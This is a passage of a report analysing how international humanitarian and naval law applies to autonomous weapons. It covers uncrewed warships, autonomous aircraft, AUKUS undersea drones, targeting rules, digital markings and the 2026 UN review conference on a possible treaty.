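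The crew requirement may be the harder obstacle. McKenzie (2024), in *Australia wants navy boats with lots of weapons, but no crew*, concedes that on a plain reading a vessel with nobody aboard cannot be a warship. But McKenzie argues that the definition was meant to keep legally authorised violence under state control, not to reserve rights for vessels with people aboard. Imura likewise thinks the crew can be ashore, but that some crew must be involved.

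The argument from purpose is persuasive for the first boat, whose operator does a crew's work from somewhere else. It is weaker for the third, where there may be nobody doing that work. The wording of the law is less of a problem for aircraft, because the 1923 rules require the crew to be exclusively military, and an aircraft with no crew does not violate that requirement.

Having people on board can even weaken the case that an uncrewed vessel is a warship under military command. In late 2023 the US Navy sent the uncrewed prototypes Ranger and Mariner across the Pacific with civilian crews, who had orders to observe and to interfere only if absolutely necessary. According to press reports, such vessels have a red button that stops the ship and returns manual control to the captain. Cheema and Sarandinaki argue that a civilian captain could make the ship legally an auxiliary rather than a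 warship, and that the button makes it harder to claim that a distant officer is fully in command.

States could settle much of this by stating their views. McKenzie considers an amendment to the Convention unlikely, since its 169 parties would have to agree, and urges Australia to publish its position. Australia has a practical reason to do so, because in February 2024 it announced plans for six large "optionally crewed" vessels. In February 2026, experts were still updating the 1994 San Remo Manual, the main non-binding guide to the law of naval warfare. That month, Zeith's *Waging warfare at sea* called on states to clarify how old naval rules apply to modern warfare.

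### Aircraft that have to communicate

An aircraft can be under military command and still be unable to do what the law expects of it. Massingham's *Radio silence* (2020) examines what autonomous military aircraft must be able to communicate in peace and in war. Most international civil aviation rules do not apply to military aircraft. But according to the working paper behind the article, military aircraft must still follow key rules that protect civil aviation, and they increasingly share the sky with airliners.

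The Queensland research group gives the example of a summons to land, which a military aircraft must be able to obey. The clearest treaty rule concerns medical aircraft, which must obey every such summons under the First Geneva Convention. The group expects armed forces to use uncrewed aircraft to evacuate casualties, so the case is realistic. A pilot who receives the order understands it, decides whether it is genuine and looks for somewhere to land. An autonomous aircraft would need to do all of this itself or pass the message to someone who could. The enemy could capture it with a fake radio call if it obeyed every one, but might shoot it down with wounded soldiers on board if it ignored them all.

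This conflicts with one attraction of autonomy, that an aircraft can keep flying when an enemy jams its radio link or when it stays silent to avoid detection. A silent aircraft can still listen without transmitting, but jamming is a harder problem, and designers would have to plan for other signals, perhaps visual ones. In a related article on the radio spectrum, Massingham (2021) notes that many increasingly autonomous devices still need the spectrum to communicate with their operating unit when necessary.

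### Australia's aviation rules

Australian safety regulations restricted autonomy more than the command requirement did. Massingham (2021), in *The law when putting autonomous military platforms on a shopping list*, reported that the Defence Aviation Safety Regulations required a qualified remote pilot who could intervene at "all stages of the flight". On the 2022 reading of command, an aircraft acting on its commander's intent could be a military aircraft without such a pilot, but the regulations would still have prevented the Australian Defence Force from deploying it.

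She warned that mistakes here could be expensive, citing Euro Hawk, a German uncrewed surveillance aircraft. Germany cancelled the project, which cost nearly US$800 million, before the aircraft entered service. One reason was that the aircraft could not get clearance to fly in European airspace, partly because it lacked the required system for sensing and avoiding other aircraft.

Australia's test case was Boeing's Loyal Wingman, an uncrewed jet that flies in a team with other aircraft. Humans oversaw its preprogrammed first test flight in early 2021, but Boeing was designing it to fly without real-time oversight. Massingham (2021), in *Boeing to build AI military aircraft in Australia*, wrote that the government would have to amend the regulations before such aircraft could fly over Australia. She also raised concerns about noise, bushfires and privacy, noting that a large fleet could accidentally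 collect a lot of personal data and that the military might have to report breaches or pay compensation.

The amendment would be simple, because the Defence Aviation Safety Authority updates the regulations every six months. Her account therefore describes the 2021 rules, and anyone designing an aircraft now needs the current edition. The larger policy question remained open in December 2025. Joyce (2025), in a paper for the Australian air force, still listed the move from partial to full autonomy among the difficulties facing aircraft such as the Loyal Wingman, now named Ghost Bat. Joyce also gives reason to doubt how expendable these aircraft are. Massingham put their price at a few million dollars each, but the engine alone costs about US$1 million, and missiles and advanced sensors can cost as much again.

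### AUKUS and undersea drones

Command becomes more complicated when allies share the technology. *AUKUS: the regulation of the ocean and the legal dangers of working together* (McKenzie and Massingham, 2023) discusses the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. On 30 May 2026 the three governments announced a joint project on AI-enabled payloads (mission equipment such as sensors) for uncrewed undersea vehicles. They expect the first deliveries in 2027. The payloads are for the three countries' own fleets, according to the Lowy Institute's *AUKUS sees the sea*.

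Close supervision is especially difficult underwater, where ordinary radio signals barely travel. Natalie Klein, a law of the sea specialist, writes in The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* that it may be impractical to have a person approve each shot by an armed undersea drone, so crewed vessels may need to work alongside the drones. Requiring an officer to monitor every decision would rule out many independent missions. The intent test would allow those missions if the officer knew how the drone was likely to behave.

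Shared software makes that knowledge harder to keep. Gerald Mako warns in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* that the partners certify autonomous systems differently and that developers may update AI components faster than anyone can validate them. An Australian officer might send out a drone whose American payload had changed since the last Australian test. The officer would still have formal authority over the drone but less reason to believe it would carry out the mission as intended.

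The partners could also disagree about the drone's legal status. In December 2016 a Chinese warship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea. The United States demanded it back, and China returned it within days. Lawyers disagreed about whether the drone was legally a ship. If another country seized an Australian drone with a shared payload and the three governments gave different accounts of its status, they would be in a weak position.

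Mako recommends that the partners agree on when autonomous systems may operate without direct human oversight, and that Australia define when a person must intervene. The agreement should also name the officer who commands each drone and require the partners to tell that officer about any update that changes how the drone behaves.

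## Targeting rules, civilian protection and the case for a new treaty

An officer who commands an autonomous weapon must still follow the targeting rules, and critics of AWS doubt that anyone can do so with such a weapon. In 2016, Massingham was concerned with whether the machine could "apply" the law. In *Testing Knowledge*, Massingham and McKenzie instead ask whether a human can use the weapon lawfully, because the law binds people.

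### Distinction and proportionality

An artillery captain is looking for an enemy howitzer shelling a town from a wide area of farmland. The captain has a drone that can circle for two hours and attack the first howitzer it recognises. From above, a howitzer looks a lot like a grain auger, a long steel tube on wheels that farmers use to fill silos. In January the augers are in sheds, and the captain can be fairly sure that the drone will hit a gun or nothing. In August dozens of them stand in the fields, and launching the same drone could break the rule of distinction. The software is no worse in August, but the captain has less reason to rely on it. Massingham and McKenzie's question covers this difference, unlike a question about the machine's abilities alone.

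Proportionality is harder, because the captain has to weigh civilian harm without knowing where the strike will be. Say the howitzer could be at any of ten firing positions, all equally likely. Nine are in empty fields. The tenth is next to a school where families are sheltering, and a strike there would probably kill ten of them. On average, the captain expects one civilian death, which might not be excessive for destroying a gun that is killing people in the town. But a captain who knew the gun was beside the school might have to hold fire.

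The result of the proportionality test depends on whether the "attack" is the launch or the strike. It seems better to judge each strike the drone might make, since otherwise a commander could make almost any strike look proportionate by adding empty fields to the search area. Under that approach, the captain can comply by keeping the drone away from the school.

Critics reply that a user who cannot foresee the particular target cannot make these judgements. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users will probably not know who or what an autonomous weapon will strike, or when and where. Even the captain's careful plan could fail if families move into a barn an hour after launch, because a drone that nobody can recall would still carry out the plan based on an outdated judgement.

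The objection is right about some uses but not others. The captain can decide without knowing which of nine empty fields the gun is in, as long as they know enough about the whole area to rule out the bad cases. This gets harder as the area grows, the flight gets longer or the description of the target gets vaguer. Someone who sends a drone to search a city for "enemy vehicles" for a week has very little information on which to base a decision.

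In a short piece on the law governing AWS, Liivoja, Massingham and colleagues write that users must be reasonably confident about how the weapon will operate before they deploy it. By that standard, the January launch is probably lawful and the week-long search probably is not. The standard is less useful to the captain in August, when the drone will usually be right and the answer depends on how much confidence counts as reasonable.

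Massingham has written less about distinction and proportionality than about precautions, and her main article on precautions concerns the defender.

### The defender's precautions on shared networks

Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires each side to protect the civilians under its control from the enemy's operations, as far as feasible, by moving them away from military objectives, not placing such objectives in or near densely populated areas, and taking other necessary precautions. In *Taking care against the computer* (2021), McKenzie and Massingham ask what this means for digital infrastructure, the hardware, systems and connections through which people use data.

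An army might keep its supply records in a commercial data centre that also stores a hospital's patient files. If enemy hackers encrypted all the data, surgeons would lose access to their patients' records even though no hardware was damaged. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence", and lawyers disagree about whether an operation like this qualifies. If Article 58 covers only attacks with physical effects, the army may have had no duty to keep its records apart from the hospital's.

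McKenzie and Massingham instead argue that Article 58 requires a response to the risk of military operations more broadly, which they call the most protective and convincing interpretation. Their practical reason is that an enemy can disable a computer system without physically damaging it, so a rule limited to physical attacks would miss much of the danger.

The text gives them some support, since the article's final paragraph refers to dangers "resulting from military operations", although its title mentions only the effects of attacks. Their case for extending the rule about densely populated areas to crowded networks and radio frequencies is weaker, because a "populated" area is normally one where people live. They accept that the drafters were thinking of tanks and soldiers, but see nothing in the wording that excludes less tangible things. The general duty to take other precautions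 would protect the hospital's files without stretching the meaning of "populated".

Separation is difficult in practice because armed forces and civilians share cables, systems and spectrum. Operations can also be very fast, especially when the attacker automates them, so a defender may have no time to react. McKenzie and Massingham conclude that designers need to build in most of the protection before a war starts.

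Their simplest proposal is to keep military and civilian networks entirely separate wherever possible, which they hope would also help an attacking algorithm recognise a valid target. They concede that the internet is too interconnected for complete separation, and ask states to identify the infrastructure they can safely isolate. The army in the example could move its supply records to its own servers, but it would probably still share power lines and fibre-optic cables with the hospital. A poor country might not be able to afford even the servers. Article 58 allows for that because it requires only what is feasible, but the hospital would still be at just as much risk.

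McKenzie and Massingham also propose "digital markings", which would let hostile code recognise protected infrastructure. They compare the markings to the red cross on a hospital roof.

A marking protects a system only from attackers who want to avoid hitting it. A military cyber unit that takes the law seriously could program its tools to skip marked systems. A criminal gang, or an army trying to terrorise civilians, could search for the markings and use them as a list of hospitals to attack. The marking would still have some value as evidence, because prosecutors at the ICC struggle to prove what a commander knew, and a commander whose tools had detected the marking could hardly claim not to have known that the system belonged to a hospital.

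Fake markings are a bigger problem. Anyone can copy a simple digital marking onto a military server in seconds, whereas an army that paints a red cross on an ammunition depot has to do it in view of satellites. After a few fakes, attackers would stop trusting the real markings. Cryptographic signatures could stop outsiders from forging markings, but they would not stop a government from signing one for its own command server. An outside body would therefore have to issue or check the markings, and it might not notice if an army later started using a hospital's computers.

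A single marking on the shared data centre would be misleading anyway, because the centre holds both kinds of data. Someone would have to mark the hospital's files separately, and the attackers would need tools precise enough to avoid them. Markings therefore work best where a state has already separated much of the data. Programmers would also have to avoid treating a missing marking as permission to attack, since IHL protects civilian systems even when they are unmarked.

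Military and civilian uses are hardest to separate in the radio spectrum. Massingham (2021), in *Automation of the Spectrum, Automation and the Spectrum*, describes the spectrum as fully renewable but limited at any one moment, with military and civilian demand both rising. In her view, automation can add to demand and interference through autonomous devices, but it can also help to manage the spectrum through software.

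Such software could create an Article 58 problem of its own. If it moves a group of military drones onto any free frequency, they may share a band with an ambulance service, and an enemy who jams the drones will jam the ambulance service's communications too. The jamming breaks no equipment, so on the narrow reading the defender might have had no duty to prevent this. On McKenzie and Massingham's reading, the defender should at least have programmed the software to avoid emergency channels.

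### Whether existing law is enough

Most of Massingham's work explains what existing law requires, which does not imply that states need no further law. In her 2021 article on Australia's military shopping list, she noted that states had not agreed whether existing IHL was adequate or whether they should add a treaty or non-binding guidance. Australia had told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that existing law applies, and had described the system of control it uses to comply. She wrote that championing, "at the very least", a better understanding of that law was a vital role for Australia, wording that neither calls for a treaty nor rules one out.

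Her direct part in the UN talks seems to have been small. The University of Queensland's list of her research group's papers includes no submission to the talks under her name. She did contribute to related expert discussions. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2021) thanked her, McKenzie and Liivoja among the participants in a June 2020 series on AWS and IHL. In 2023, after she had left the university, the group published reports by Rosia Cavdarski, Lauren Sanders and Rain Liivoja on what states had said about weapons reviews at the UN talks.

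The ICRC (2026) wants new law, and in March 2026 it argued that some of the most effective weapons treaties came before the weapons were in wide use, citing the 1868 declaration against certain exploding bullets and the later ban on blinding lasers. It called for a ban on unpredictable AWS, meaning those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. An ICRC (2026) working paper published in August also called for a ban on AWS that target people. Under its proposals, users could direct other AWS only at objects that are military by nature, such as tanks.

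Of these proposals, the ban on unpredictable weapons would change the law least. If users must already be reasonably confident about how an AWS will operate, they cannot lawfully use one whose effects nobody can predict. A treaty would still help, because it would give weapons reviewers a specific prohibition to check against and make it harder for a government to settle for a very low standard of confidence.

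The ban on targeting people would be new, since IHL allows attacks on enemy soldiers. The case for it is that a soldier can stop being a lawful target in seconds, by surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight, and a machine may not recognise this. A tank's status is more stable. The limit to objects that are military by nature would also be new. At present an army may attack a farmhouse that enemy snipers are using, but the house is a military objective only while they use it, and software would have to infer that use from people's behaviour there. Both limits would remove the need for the judgements that a user is least able to make in advance. They would also bar armies from some attacks that are now lawful, which is one reason to expect resistance.

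In a 2025 post, Massingham and Ansha Krishnan cited the ICRC's call for prohibitions and limits on autonomous weapons systems. Massingham worked for the ICRC and then the Australian Red Cross that year, so the citation is poor evidence that she had changed her mind. She could also have supported the call without changing her mind, because someone can believe both that the law already covers these systems and that more specific rules would be useful.

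### The 2026 review conference

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and a separate protocol for each kind of weapon it regulates. A protocol binds only the states that join it. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In 2023 states gave a Group of Governmental Experts three years to work out the elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. According to a UN transcript, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The agreed definition, as reported in the Japanese news article *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), covers systems that identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing.

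States should keep these weapons under a responsible human chain of command and set suitable limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area. People should be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much. The report adds that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and Massingham and McKenzie start from the same principle.

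These limits would let the artillery captain make a judgement before launch, so the report partly answers the objection about foreseeability. But it sets no maximum area or flight time. The ICRC complained that the group had failed to agree on prohibitions and had mostly restated general principles. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but is not in the final text.

Support for a treaty was broad by then. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, says that 50 states, including France, Germany, Brazil and Italy but not the United Kingdom, called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate. A week later, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the convention's parties to start negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus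 voted against, and China abstained.

The UN (2025) lists Australia's neighbours New Zealand, Kiribati and Nauru among the 44 states behind a joint paper on the talks in November 2025, but not Australia. Australia's absence from the list is evidence from only one document, but it fits the cautious position that Massingham had described four years earlier.

In a paper before the review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, the American government said it preferred a non-binding document because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama replied that states should settle their remaining disagreements by negotiating a protocol instead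 of repeating the discussion. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a slower version of their plan, with a deadline in 2028.

| Proposal | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Slower protocol plan | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
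| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 a year |

Løvold (2026) describes the last night from the side of the treaty's supporters in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning on 21 November, states were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold also blames the United States for helping to weaken the text earlier in the week.

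The expert group has until 2028 to recommend, by consensus, whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while admitting that people could view it pessimistically. The pessimistic view is easier to defend because, although the group has moved from collecting elements to drafting a text, as 日本時事新聞 points out, the states that opposed a treaty in November can block one again in 2028.

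Løvold thinks that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere, as some did with landmines. When talks under the same convention produced only weak limits on mines in 1996, a group of governments negotiated a ban on anti-personnel mines outside it and signed it the following year. Landmines are a close comparison because a soldier who lays a mine does not know who will step on it, and the general targeting rules had not solved that problem. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the ban, and in 2025 five of Russia's neighbours gave notice that they were leaving it. Major powers could also refuse to join a treaty on autonomous weapons, and members could leave it. In any war between states outside the treaty, the limits on these weapons would still come mainly from the general rules of IHL.
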